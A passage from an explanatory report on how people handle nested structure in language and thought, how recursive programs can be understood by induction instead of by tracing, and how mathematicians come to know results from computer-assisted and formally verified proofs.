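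Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater had already argued that experience shapes how much nesting people can handle. In *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999), they trained small neural networks to predict the next word in artificial languages with nested clauses. The networks had no separate grammar or built-in maximum depth, but they got worse as nesting deepened, roughly as people do. On this view, people are good at the structures they have practised, and no unlimited competence underlies their limited performance.

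Karlsson found no genuine examples of the construction in which each noun is the object of the verb one level further in, as in the third and fourth report sentences. This suggests that people get very little practice with it. Psychologists have therefore based much of their evidence about nesting on a type of sentence that people almost never meet.

The most promising theory combines the explanations based on experience and memory. Richard Futrell and colleagues proposed in 2020 that readers have a patchy memory of the words so far and fill the gaps with what is likely in their language. An English reader with a patchy memory of three nouns will probably reconstruct a more common sentence that needs only two verbs. A German reader has seen many more clauses that end in a verb, so is more likely to reconstruct the correct sentence. *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions*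 (2026) calls this approach the best current explanation of the missing verb.

This theory still depends on memory being imperfect, and the results with digits support that, since they involve neither grammar nor familiar sentences. But the limit can't be a fixed number of levels if the same person notices a missing verb in Dutch and overlooks it in English.

### Questions inside questions

Questions in a conversation can nest too. Suppose a customer asks whether a shop can deliver a sofa by Friday. The assistant asks for her postcode, and she asks whether he needs the one for her home or her office. He says the office, she gives him the postcode, and he tells her that Friday is fine. Three questions are open at once, and they are answered in reverse order.

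Stephen Levinson (2013), in *Recursion in Pragmatics*, argues that centre-embedding goes much deeper in conversation than in the grammar of sentences. He concludes that this casts doubt on the usual explanations of why people can't cope with nested clauses. If people can keep track of several unanswered questions over many turns of a conversation, their trouble with nested clauses can't come from a general inability to return to something unfinished.

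The comparison is indirect because two people share the task in a conversation, and either can remind the other of an unanswered question. The content of an answer also helps match it to its question. "Friday is fine" can only answer the question about delivery, whereas in the report sentences a bank, an owner or an editor could all have done the hiring. Levinson collected real conversations and did not test how much each speaker could remember. His examples still rule out a universal limit of two or three levels, because they show that people can manage deep nesting under favourable conditions.

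### Shapes and tones

A person may complete a nested pattern correctly without understanding the nesting. Experiments on animals show especially clearly how to rule out simpler explanations. Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, trained two crows to peck brackets in the orders `{ ( ) }` and `{ [ ] }`, then gave them round and square brackets together for the first time. A crow that had only learned to peck opening brackets before closing ones would produce `( [ ) ]` as often as `( [ ] )`. The crows chose a nested order in 80 of 212 trials and a crossed order in 38. To rule out the simpler explanation, the test needed both a new combination of brackets and a wrong answer that the simpler rule would produce.

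Mauricio Martins and colleagues have applied similar standards to people, using patterns that contain smaller copies of themselves. For example, a large shape might have three smaller ones around it. A recursive rule surrounds each of those with three even smaller ones, and so on. An iterative rule can produce the same final picture by adding shapes at a fixed level until that level is complete. Participants see the first three steps and choose between two pictures for the fourth. Because the final pictures can be identical, a difference in performance must come from how people understand the rule.

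The same method works with music. *Recursive music elucidates neural mechanisms* (Martins, Fischmeister and colleagues, 2020) describes melodies in which each note at one level is accompanied by three higher notes at the next, each about a third as long. Four levels contain 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 notes, but one rule generates them. In earlier work by the group, people without musical training could learn such rules. Those who were good at recursion in music also tended to be good at recursion in pictures and at the Tower of Hanoi.

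Martins, Cook and Villringer (2026), in *Recursion beyond language*, tested whether this ability depends on language by giving people a second task. One group of 48 continued recursive pictures and another group of 48 continued iterative ones. Both groups meanwhile had to remember a checkerboard pattern, name examples of a category such as fruit, or count down aloud in threes.

| Second task | Correct, recursive pictures | Correct, iterative pictures |
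|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 87% |
| Checkerboard | 85% | 83% |
| Naming words | 75% | 70% |
| Counting down in threes | 78% | 70% |

Naming words and counting down both disrupted the iterative picture task more than the recursive one. If people needed language for recursion in particular, naming words should have disrupted the recursive task more. But naming words did reduce accuracy on the recursive pictures, so that task doesn't seem to rely on a purely visual ability either. The researchers conclude that none of the theories they tested fully explains the results.

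The response times make the results harder to interpret. Naming and counting made people slightly faster on the recursive pictures and slower on the iterative ones. An analysis of speed and accuracy together suggests that people who were naming or counting answered on less evidence. Different people did the two main tasks, and they chose between only two pictures, so a guess was right half the time.

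The experiment is better evidence of how people apply rules than of how they handle depth. To choose the fourth picture, a person only has to apply the rule to the smallest shapes in the third, with no earlier level left to finish. That may be why people do well on a picture with four levels and badly on a sentence with three embedded clauses. It may also explain why performance fell more on the iterative task, if people doing it had to keep track of which shapes the last step had added.

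### Repetitions of repetitions

Nesting can even make something easier to remember. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) studied sequences made from two sounds or two images. They propose that people store a sequence as a short description in a mental language. The language has instructions for staying on the same item, for switching to the other, and for repeating, and any repetition can contain another.

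In this language, AAABBB can be described as "play an item three times, then switch, and do all that twice". Changing "twice" to "four times" gives a description of AAABBBAAABBB. That sequence is twice as long, but both descriptions contain two instructions and two digits, so the two sequences are equally complex in this theory. An irregular sequence of twelve items would need a much longer description.

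In five experiments, participants heard or saw a sequence many times and had to notice when an item was wrong. The sequences had up to 16 items, as in AABBABABAABBABAB, far more than anyone could remember one by one. The length of a sequence's shortest description predicted how complex people found it and how well they spotted mistakes, and it fitted the results better than six other measures of complexity. People also used simpler statistical regularities, such as how often a B follows an A, but these did not fully explain the results.

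The railway puzzles supported the same idea, but Planton's group tested it on many more sequences and against rival measures. Their findings still cover only patterns made from two different items, and the task was to recognise a mistake rather than work out an answer.

A repetition inside a repetition gives people much less to keep in mind than a clause inside a clause. Someone listening to AAABBB over and over needs to remember the rule and their place in it, but not a separate unfinished item for each level.

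### Beliefs about beliefs

"Anna thinks that Ben suspects that Clara knows that David wants the job" is right-branching and grammatically easy to follow, but its content is nested. The reader has to treat Clara's knowledge as part of what Ben suspects, and Ben's suspicion as part of what Anna thinks. Anna may be wrong about Ben, and Ben may be wrong about Clara.

Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall (1998), in *Theory-of-Mind Deficits and Causal Attributions*, gave students short stories about social situations and asked what the characters believed about one another. Students coped well with a few levels of nested belief, but made many more mistakes at about the fifth level. They made far fewer mistakes on questions about the facts of the stories, so they had not just forgotten what happened. Other researchers often cite this as evidence that people can follow four or five levels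 of belief. The number depends partly on whether the count includes the reader's own belief about the first character.

Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues disagreed in *The Ease and Extent of Recursive Mindreading, Across Implicit and Explicit Tasks* (2015), arguing that earlier tests had serious flaws and that people normally work out beliefs by watching others, not from sentences full of "thinks that". They presented stories either as acted scenes or as spoken descriptions. Participants did well up to seven levels of nesting in both formats, with some signs that the acted scenes were easier.

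Representing all seven levels would be remarkable, but participants may not have needed to. They chose between two options, and a person can sometimes reject the wrong one without working through every level. For example, if the wrong option misstates what Clara knows, they don't need to consider what Anna thinks about Ben.

Rebecca Wilson, Ian Apperly and colleagues (2023) designed stricter questions in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* At five levels of nesting, people answered 80% of the original questions correctly but only 17% of the stricter ones. In a second experiment, people answered 45% of questions correctly when they had large rewards for accuracy, unlimited time and a strategy to follow. These results suggest that following nested beliefs is slow and deliberate, like other recursive reasoning, and that O'Grady's participants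 relied at least partly on easier ways to find the answer.

### Depth and material

The result with digits is the best candidate for a limit on depth alone. People averaged at most about two correct pairs however many they heard, and they could not use grammar, meaning or familiarity to help them. But the deeper lists were also longer, so even this result does not measure the effect of depth alone.

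The other limits depend on the material. Two embedded clauses can be easy or hard to understand depending on their order, whether one contains a pronoun, and the reader's language. Five levels of nested belief are manageable or nearly impossible depending on the question. A fourth level of a visual pattern adds little difficulty, because the rule stays the same and people don't have to remember an unfinished part while they work through another.

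## Understanding a recursive program without tracing it

In 1936, Alan Turing set out to define exactly what a person can calculate by following rules. Under his definition, a person with enough paper can trace any program, one small step at a time. Many recursive functions take far too many steps for this to be practical, but a reader can often still understand them by reasoning about what they return.

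### Turing's human computer

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a clerk who writes symbols on squared paper. The clerk sees only a limited number of squares at a time and has a limited number of "states of mind". The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine the next step. In each step, the clerk either changes at most one symbol or looks at a nearby square, and may also switch to another state of mind.

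Turing justified these limits by pointing out that human memory and perception are limited. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. If a long mathematical paper referred to "Theorem 157767733443477", readers would have to compare the number with others figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil. The clerk can therefore break anything complicated into simple steps, and can write more on the paper instead of remembering more.

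Turing also considered a clerk who stops work after every step and must first leave a note explaining how to carry out the next step and write the next note. Infostory's *Alan Turing On Computable Numbers* (2013) quotes his conclusion that this note and the symbols on the paper completely determine how far the computation has got. A line such as `3 + (2 + total(1))` in a trace by substitution records progress in much the same way.

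So working memory doesn't limit which programs a person can trace on paper, if they copy accurately. But Turing set no limit on paper or the number of steps.

### Ackermann's function

A function named after the German mathematician Wilhelm Ackermann shows how quickly the steps can get out of hand. It takes two whole numbers, neither of them negative, and the only arithmetic it does is to add or subtract 1. This is the usual definition:

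```python
def ack(m, n):
    if m == 0: return n + 1
    if n == 0: return ack(m - 1, 1)
    return ack(m - 1, ack(m, n - 1))
```

| Call | Result | Calls made in all | Most calls open at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ack(1, 3)` | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| `ack(2, 3)` | 9 | 44 | 10 |
| `ack(3, 3)` | 61 | 2,432 | 63 |

A careful person could trace `ack(2, 3)` on one sheet of paper. Tracing `ack(3, 3)` at ten seconds a call would take nearly seven hours. The result of `ack(4, 2)` has 19,729 digits, and the function can reach it only by repeatedly adding 1, so neither a person nor a computer will ever finish that trace.

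Seven hours of tracing would also teach the person little beyond the fact that `ack(3, 3)` is 61. They would not know why it is 61 or what `ack(3, 4)` is.

### Reasoning about one level at a time

In *Go To Statement Considered Harmful* (1968), Dijkstra argued that people are better at grasping static relations than at picturing processes that unfold in time. Programmers write a text, but they care about the process it sets off in the machine. He therefore advised them to make the connection between the text and the process as simple as possible. He objected to jumps from one line of a program to another because they make it hard to tell from the text what has happened so far.

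Dijkstra based this on his own judgement and did not test it. Blasius's students had trouble with a few dozen calls, which is consistent with Dijkstra's view but doesn't show that they would have done better with static relations.

With recursion, the distance between text and process is especially large. One way to deal with it is to treat a function as a fixed relation between inputs and results, and to check this relation for a single call. The check has five steps:

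1. State what the function should return, and for which inputs. Programmers call this a specification.
2. Check that the base case meets the specification.
3. Assume that the function meets it for all smaller inputs.
4. Check that, on this assumption, it also meets it for the current input.
5. Show that the inputs of the recursive calls really are smaller, so that the calls must eventually reach the base case.

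Mathematicians call this proof by induction. Here is a function to try it on:

```python
def largest(items):
    if len(items) == 1:
        return items[0]
    best = largest(items[1:])
    return items[0] if items[0] > best else best
```

The specification is that `largest` returns the largest number in any non-empty list. In the base case, the list has a single number, which must be the largest. For a longer list, we assume that the recursive call finds the largest number in the rest of the list. The largest number overall is then either the first one or `best`, and the last line returns whichever is greater. Because `items[1:]` is one item shorter than `items`, the calls eventually reach a list with one item.

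For a list of fifty numbers, a trace would have fifty calls open at its deepest point. With the proof, the reader only has to think about one call and one assumption at a time, and the result covers every non-empty list. The proof also shows why the specification has to exclude the empty list. In Python, an empty list without its first item is still an empty list, so `largest([])` would keep calling itself on the same input.

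The third step may seem to assume what we want to prove, but it makes the assumption only about smaller inputs. The result for one item justifies the result for two, which justifies the result for three, and so on. The argument becomes circular only if someone leaves out the fifth step, as this useless function shows:

```python
def sort_numbers(items):
    return sort_numbers(items)
```

Suppose the function is supposed to return the numbers in ascending order. It has no base case to check, and if the inner call returns the sorted numbers, the outer call does too. The function passes every check except the last, which it fails because the list never gets shorter.

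### Finding the right specification

The checks are often easy, and most of the work goes into finding a specification to check. For example, the tail-recursive function `count_tail` counts how often `x` occurs in a list. A proof needs the general specification that `count_tail(items, x, w)` returns `w` plus the number of occurrences in `items`. The more obvious specification, that it returns the number of occurrences, is true of the first call, when `w` is 0, but not of the inner calls, which can start with some occurrences already counted.

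The base case then returns `w` plus zero, which is correct. For a longer list, the recursive call starts with `w + found` and adds the occurrences in the rest of the list, so it returns the right total.

This may explain why accumulating variables made it harder for Baron and Feitelson's participants to fill in a missing base case. They knew what the whole function should return but had to work out what each inner call should return.

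Pointers make specifications harder still. Suppose the specification of `reverse`, a recursive function that reverses a linked list, is that `reverse(node)` reverses the list starting at `node`, returns its new first record, and changes no other records. After the recursive call, the records that followed `node` are in reverse order, so the one that came right after `node` is now last. `node` still points to that record because the inner call did not change `node`. The next two lines put `node` after that record and make `node` the new end of the list.

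This reasoning works for three records or three thousand. Leaving out the words about other records would create a gap in the proof, because we could no longer conclude that `node` still points to the same place.

Induction can prove that a statement about a function is correct, but not that the statement covers everything the function does. In Baron and Feitelson's 2023 study, seven people answered that `reverse` returns the last element of the list. Induction would not have shown them that their answer was incomplete, because it is true and passes all five checks. In a list with one element, that element is the last, and in a longer list, the last element of the rest is also the last element of the whole.

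For a loop, the counterpart to the specification of a recursive call is an invariant, a statement that is true after every round of the loop. In `factorial_loop`, the invariant is that `result` equals the product of the numbers from 1 to `i`. It is true after the first round, and each further round keeps it true. When the loop ends, `i` is n, so `result` is n factorial.

There is little evidence on how well people use these methods. Some of Blasius's students gave up tracing the largest inputs, which suggests that people turn to this kind of reasoning when tracing gets too long. Some students at the University of the Witwatersrand could trace recursive functions but not write them, which suggests that practice in tracing doesn't automatically teach this reasoning. But none of these researchers asked anyone to state and prove a specification or an invariant. A proper test would be to teach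 one group to reason this way and another to trace, then compare how well they describe unfamiliar functions and find the bugs in them.

### When the inputs get larger

The inputs to `largest` obviously shrink, but in Ackermann's function the second input can grow enormously. For example, while working out `ack(3, 3)`, the computer calls `ack(2, 29)`, where the first input has fallen by only 1. The function still always halts, because every recursive call either lowers the first input or keeps it the same and lowers the second. The second input can fall only so many times before the first has to fall too, and the first can fall only `m` times in all. However, the calculation may take longer than anyone could wait.

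Knowing that it halts, we can replace thousands of calls with a few formulas:

```
ack(1, n) = n + 2
ack(2, n) = 2n + 3
ack(3, n) = 2^(n + 3) − 3
```

Each formula follows from the one before it. The proof of the third starts with n = 0, where `ack(3, 0)` calls `ack(2, 1)` and returns 5, which is 2³ − 3. For a larger n, if the inner call, `ack(3, n - 1)`, returns 2^(n + 2) − 3, then by the second formula the outer call doubles this and adds 3, which gives 2^(n + 3) − 3. So `ack(3, 3)` is 2⁶ − 3, or 61, and `ack(3, 4)` is 125, which would have taken 10,307 calls to find by tracing.

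McCarthy's function is harder because even its first call goes in the wrong direction. It appeared earlier as `f`, but its usual name is the 91 function, and it is usually written like this:

M(n) = n − 10 if n is above 100, and otherwise M(M(n + 11)).

The specification is that M(n) halts and returns 91 for every whole number n up to 101, including negative ones. M(99) starts by calling M(110), so the inputs don't shrink in the ordinary sense. What shrinks is the distance from n up to 101, and measuring it turns the earlier explanation of the constant result into a proof. Assume, then, that the specification holds for every number up to 101 that is closer to 101 than n is. There are three cases:

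| n | The inner call, M(n + 11), returns | So M(n) equals |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | (there is no inner call) | 101 − 10 = 91 |
| 90 to 100 | (n + 11) − 10 = n + 1 | M(n + 1) |
| 89 or less | 91, by assumption | M(91) |

When n is between 90 and 100, n + 1 is closer to 101, so by assumption M(n + 1) is 91. When n is 89 or less, n + 11 is at most 100 and is closer to 101 than n, so the assumption applies to the inner call. It also applies to the outer call, because 91 is closer to 101 than n is. M(n) is therefore 91 for every n up to 100.

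*Partiality and Recursion in Higher-order Logic* (2012) also proves the result by induction on 101 − n, and explains why nested recursion is awkward. To show that the outer call halts, we have to know what the inner call returns, but we can't say what it returns without knowing that it halts. The proof above avoids this problem by proving both at once. Ackermann's function is nested too, but the outer call's first input is smaller whatever the inner call returns, so we could prove that the function halts before finding any of the formulas.

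The proof is routine once someone thinks of measuring the distance to 101, but finding that measure is hard for software as well as for people. *Automatic Termination Analysis of Programs Containing Arithmetic Predicates* calls the function a good test for automatic verification systems and says that researchers worked hard to prove that it halts. The paper's algorithm has to guess a quantity that falls from one call to the next, and for this function it uses 100 minus the input.

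A good proof can also still work after a change that makes the computation much longer. Knuth discusses a version of the function that uses 91 nested calls instead of two and adds 901 to the input instead of 11, based on a problem in a textbook by Zohar Manna. Tracing the original function from 91 takes 21 calls, and tracing this version takes 911. But if n is between 90 and 100, the first 90 nested calls each subtract 10, which reduces n + 901 to n + 1, so M(n) again equals M(n + 1).

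### A function that nobody can finish checking

The Collatz function, which most of the students in Tunnell Wilson's course traced correctly, looks simpler than any of these:

```python
def collatz(n):
    if n == 1: return 1
    if n % 2 == 0: return collatz(n // 2)
    return collatz(3 * n + 1)
```

The natural specification for the recursive Collatz function is that it returns 1 for every positive whole number. The base case returns 1, and if the recursive call returns 1, so does the current call. Only the fifth step remains, which is to prove that the recursion reaches the base case from every positive whole number. Nobody has done this since Lothar Collatz introduced the problem in 1937.

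We can show that three quarters of all numbers lead to a smaller number within three calls. An even number shrinks in one call. An odd number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 can be written as 4a + 1. It becomes 12a + 4, then 6a + 2, then 3a + 1, which is smaller than the starting number unless that number was 1. The remaining numbers have the form 4a + 3 and lead to 12a + 10, 6a + 5, 18a + 16 and 9a + 8, which is more than twice the starting number. Some of them fall soon afterwards, and others keep climbing for a long time. Starting from 27, the function reaches 9,232 and needs 111 recursive calls to get down to 1.

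The rules alone don't guarantee that the calls end. Given −5, the same function calls itself on −14, −7, −20, −10 and then −5 again, and repeats this cycle forever. A proof that the calls end for positive numbers would therefore have to use a fact that isn't true of negative ones.

Barina has used computers to trace the function for every number below 2⁷¹ (about 2.4 billion trillion), according to *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture for all n&lt;2^N* (2026). The paper proposes a faster algorithm that should reach 2⁷⁷ with similar computing resources. It also says that a proof of the conjecture "appears to be out of reach with current techniques".

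These checks are good evidence that any exception must be very large, but they can't rule one out. In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. The conjecture first fails at 906,150,257, so testing every limit up to 900 million would have found no exception.

### Why no general method exists

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. No procedure can do this correctly in every case, so none can carry out the fifth step for every program, and people sometimes have to guess at a measure such as the distance to 101.

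To see why, suppose that someone has written a function `halts(program, data)` that always gives the right answer. We could then use it in this one:

```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        return contrary(program)
    return 0
```

If `halts` predicts that `contrary(contrary)` will finish, `contrary` calls itself again on the same input and never finishes. If `halts` predicts that the call will run forever, `contrary` returns 0 straight away. The prediction is wrong either way, so `halts` can't exist.

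Turing proved something slightly different, and later writers restated it in terms of halting. His machines print digits, and he asked whether a given machine will keep printing them forever. He imagined a machine that goes through the descriptions of all machines, tests each one, and copies one digit from the output of each machine that passes. Eventually it reaches its own description, and to write its next digit it must first compute that same digit. In this report's terms, this is a recursive call on the same input with no base case. Turing knew a more direct proof but worried that it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

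He also proved that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a 0. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general theorem. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

An example shows how Rice's theorem follows from the halting problem. Suppose we had a reliable way to tell whether any given program returns 91 for the input 50. Take some other program whose halting we want to know about, and put it in front of McCarthy's function:

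```python
def combined(n):
    program(data)
    return M(n)
```

`combined(50)` returns 91 if `program(data)` finishes, and otherwise never returns. So anyone who could tell whether `combined(50)` returns 91 could also tell whether `program(data)` halts, and we have just seen that no procedure can do that for every program. A similar argument works for other properties, including whether a function sorts its input or meets its specification.

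These theorems are about machines, but they also apply to people who follow a definite method. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* explains Turing's argument that his machines could do anything a person can do by following such a method. If a person had a definite method for deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, a machine could carry it out, and no such machine exists. This is true however intelligent or fast the person is. Nobody has shown that a person can reliably settle the question for arbitrary programs, although some philosophers think that human insight goes beyond any definite method.

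The theorems assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a fixed amount, so a program that receives no outside input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, someone could wait to see which happens, but the number of possible states is so large that this is useless in practice.

The theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs, but they don't prevent anyone from understanding a particular program. The proof for the 91 function only had to work for that function, so it could use a fact about it, the distance to 101, that would be no help with `collatz`.

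Software can also avoid the problem if it doesn't have to answer every time. An automatic checker can look for a shrinking quantity and report an inconclusive result if it finds none. A system can also accept only recursive definitions whose inputs visibly get smaller. Every program it accepts will halt, but it also rejects some that would have halted. *Partiality and Recursion in Higher-order Logic* mentions that nested recursion like that in McCarthy's function causes difficulties for systems with such restrictions.

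The halting problem does not explain the lack of progress on the Collatz function. John Conway proved in 1972 that no procedure can settle the corresponding question for every function in a broader family that includes it, but his proof does not rule out an answer for any single member of the family. Somebody may yet find a quantity that shrinks for every positive number, and the proof could be short.

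## Knowing a result whose computation no one can follow

The formula for `ack(3, n)` gives the value of `ack(3, 4)` without anyone having to trace its 10,307 calls. Some results have no known shortcut, and people accept a computer's answer even though nobody can follow all of the computation. Philosophers have argued for nearly fifty years about whether people know such a result in the way they know the result of an ordinary proof. The argument began with a theorem about colouring maps.

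### The four-colour theorem

In 1852, Francis Guthrie noticed while colouring a map of England's counties that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. Thomas recounts in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that Guthrie asked his brother whether this was true of every map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that it is in 1976, with the help of a computer.

Their proof starts much like a proof by induction. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. If this map had a country with only three neighbours, we could shrink that country to nothing, colour the rest with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that its neighbours don't use. Four colours would then be enough for the whole map, so it can't have such a country.

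Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument like this shows that the smallest five-colour map can't contain it. A set of arrangements is unavoidable if that map would have to contain at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible arrangements therefore proves the theorem.

In 1879, Alfred Kempe thought he had found such a set with only four members: single countries with two, three, four or five neighbours. His argument for five neighbours was wrong, as Percy Heawood pointed out eleven years later. Appel and Haken needed 1,834 arrangements (Cook, 2026, *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*).

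They used the computer to check that each arrangement is reducible. In the simplest case, the program goes through every colouring of the ring of countries around the arrangement. It has to show that each colouring extends to the countries inside, or that swapping some colours leads to one that does. The largest rings had 14 countries. Such a ring has 199,291 colourings, even if we count colourings that differ only in which colour is which as the same. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 23 days without a break to go through them once.

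Other parts of the proof took hundreds of pages of hand calculation. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, repeat Appel's story about an early talk at Berkeley, where people over 40 doubted that a proof by computer could be correct and people under 40 doubted that 700 pages of hand calculations could be. In the 1980s, a student named Ulrich Schmidt found an error in the proof. Appel and Haken replied that it did not affect the result and described a routine for correcting such errors.

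### Whether the proof is an experiment

In 1979, Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem was the first mathematical theorem that people know only from experience. Proofs are traditionally surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can check them definitively by hand (Beisbart, 2021, *Opacity thought through*). Nobody could check the computer's part of the four-colour proof by hand in a lifetime. We believe the result because we trust the computer, for the same sort of reasons that we trust a laboratory instrument. Tymoczko concluded that running the program was an experiment, and that mathematics now had to allow for experimental error.

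Secco and Pereira object that he uses "survey" loosely, sometimes for seeing a whole proof at a glance and sometimes for checking every step. They borrow Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, which is being able to check each step, and global surveyability, which is being able to see that the steps are sufficient. The four-colour proof is globally but not locally surveyable, because a reader can see why 1,834 successful checks would prove the theorem but can't carry them all out.

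Other philosophers denied that anything had changed. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that long hand calculations also rest partly on experience, because a reader has to assume that whoever did them was careful. Kempe's mistake supports their view, since his proof misled people for eleven years even though it was short enough for any mathematician to check. Paul Teller thought that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. An expert's argument isn't a new kind of argument just because a student can't follow it, and Teller saw no reason to treat a computer's differently.

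In a more ambitious reply from 1998, Tyler Burge tries to show that knowledge obtained from a computer can still be a priori, meaning that its justification comes from reasoning rather than observation. A mathematician who uses a lemma proved last week relies on memory, but the reliability of memory isn't one of the premises of the new proof. As Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Burge calls memory "purely preservative" in this role. It keeps a belief available without adding to its justification.

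Burge also holds that we may believe what other people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it, and Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* notes that he later extended this account to computer-aided proof. On this view, we may believe a program's output on the same terms, and our justification is the mathematics that the program carried out. We could still be wrong, as we could when we misremember a lemma.

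The analogy with memory is imperfect because someone who remembers a lemma has usually understood its proof at some point, whereas nobody has ever followed all the reducibility checks. Testimony is a closer match but more controversial. Malmgren questions whether it can provide a priori knowledge at all.

This dispute matters less than it may seem, because a result can be known partly from experience and still be more certain than one worked out by hand. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem is known partly from experience, but held that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

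### Opacity to a person at a time

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined epistemic opacity for scientific computing in general. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

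Opacity in the first sense can vary from one person to another and disappear with effort. A run of `fib(5)` is opaque to someone who has not traced it yet, but may no longer be after a few minutes of tracing. Opacity also depends on background knowledge. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) point out that someone who knows how a circuit adds two digits can treat the addition as a single step, so a very short machine-code program need not be opaque to them.

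The second sense depends on what we count as impossible. If only logical contradictions count, no computation that ends is essentially opaque, because Turing's clerk could follow it with unlimited paper and time. Durán and Formanek instead use the limits of a human life, which include finite time, space and mental capacity. By that standard, `ack(3, 3)` is opaque only to someone without the roughly seven hours it takes to trace, while `ack(4, 2)` is essentially opaque because no one could live long enough to trace it.

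The four-colour checks are harder to classify. One person could not do them all, but a large enough group might divide them up. Each member would then have to take the others' word for the rest, which is the kind of dependence Burge wrote about. Humphreys considers computational opacity a different problem, because in practice no group could reproduce most simulations.

Language models are opaque in Humphreys's sense too. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) points out that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps behind an output in real time. Slowing the model down would not help much, because someone who checked every multiplication would know that the arithmetic was right but still have little idea why the model gave that answer.

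Beisbart raises this difficulty as an objection to Humphreys. If the relevant elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at each date, scientists may know all of them from the output. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its results arise. On this definition, a climate model's prediction that sea level will rise by 0.44 metres could still be opaque to a scientist who had somehow checked every addition.

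### Relying on a reliable process

Durán and Formanek accept that most scientific simulations are essentially opaque, but argue that we can still know their results. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, we are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow the philosopher Alvin Goldman's comparison of a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. If such a machine makes a good cup, the next is likely to be good too, which isn't true of a bad machine that made a good cup by luck.

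Since nobody can inspect all the steps, evidence of reliability has to come from elsewhere. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measurements. They can also build models with different structures and see whether a result appears in all of them. One group did this with two simulations of an epidemic, only one of which represented Italy's inhabitants individually. Researchers can also look at earlier successes and failures, or ask experts, although Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion alone a weak source.

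Each kind of evidence must also be reliable. For example, a simulation that uses random numbers can go wrong if its random number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek require researchers to give reasons for trusting their checks, but admit to not knowing where this chain of reasons ends. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises further problems, including opaque errors, how a process passes its reliability on to a belief in its results, and whether we can judge a system's reliability without considering what is inside it. Durán (2025) has nevertheless extended the theory to machine learning.

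A good record also helps only if the next case resembles the earlier ones. A program that always answers "yes" when asked whether Pólya's conjecture holds up to a given limit would be right for more than 900 million limits in a row before its first mistake. A weather model's record is informative because the model is used in broadly similar conditions every week, but a system that proves new theorems may be given a kind of problem for which it has no record.

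### What a proof checker verifies

A proof checker lets people accept a proof without relying on the track record of whoever found it. Somebody writes a formal proof, in which every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. The checker, a program such as Lean, tests each step and rejects the proof if one fails. A source that is right once in a thousand attempts is good enough if the checker rejects the other 999. People still have to trust the checker, but its central part, the kernel, is small enough to study, and the same kernel checks proofs in every field.

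Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005 with a similar program called Coq. Thomas and three colleagues had already reduced the number of arrangements to 633, but they still needed a computer to check them. Gonthier's proof covers both the part people had done by hand and the part they had left to special programs. He wrote his own program for the reducibility checks, proved in Coq that it was correct, and ran it in Coq. Nobody can follow the whole run, but a sceptic now has to doubt Coq or the computer it ran on, instead of hundreds of pages and a program written for one theorem.

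Human referees can't always offer this much assurance. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof about the densest way to stack balls, twelve referees worked on it for four years. The magazine Science reported that they were only "99 percent" certain it was correct and could not vouch for the computer calculations. Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014.

With a formal proof, a mathematician only needs to understand the technical terms in the statement of the theorem, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. This can take some care. Lean accepts the following theorem, for example:

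```lean
theorem odd_looking : (3 : Nat) - 5 = 0 := rfl
```

`Nat` means the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and `rfl` makes Lean check that both sides have the same value. They do, because Lean's subtraction for these numbers is defined to give 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative. Someone who doesn't know this definition may misread any theorem that uses this subtraction.

A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every map with fewer than zero countries needs only one colour" has a valid proof, since there are no such maps. The reader also has to check the axioms, because anyone can add the result they want as a new axiom and then prove it in one line. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, so this is easy to check.

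Reading the statements still takes much less work than reading the proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which, by its account, mathematicians had made no real progress for at least a decade. According to Willison (2026), an internal version of its Astra model produced the solutions, which came with formal versions in Lean. A file in the release lists the main results with the axioms each one uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader checking the translation into Lean therefore has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

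### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

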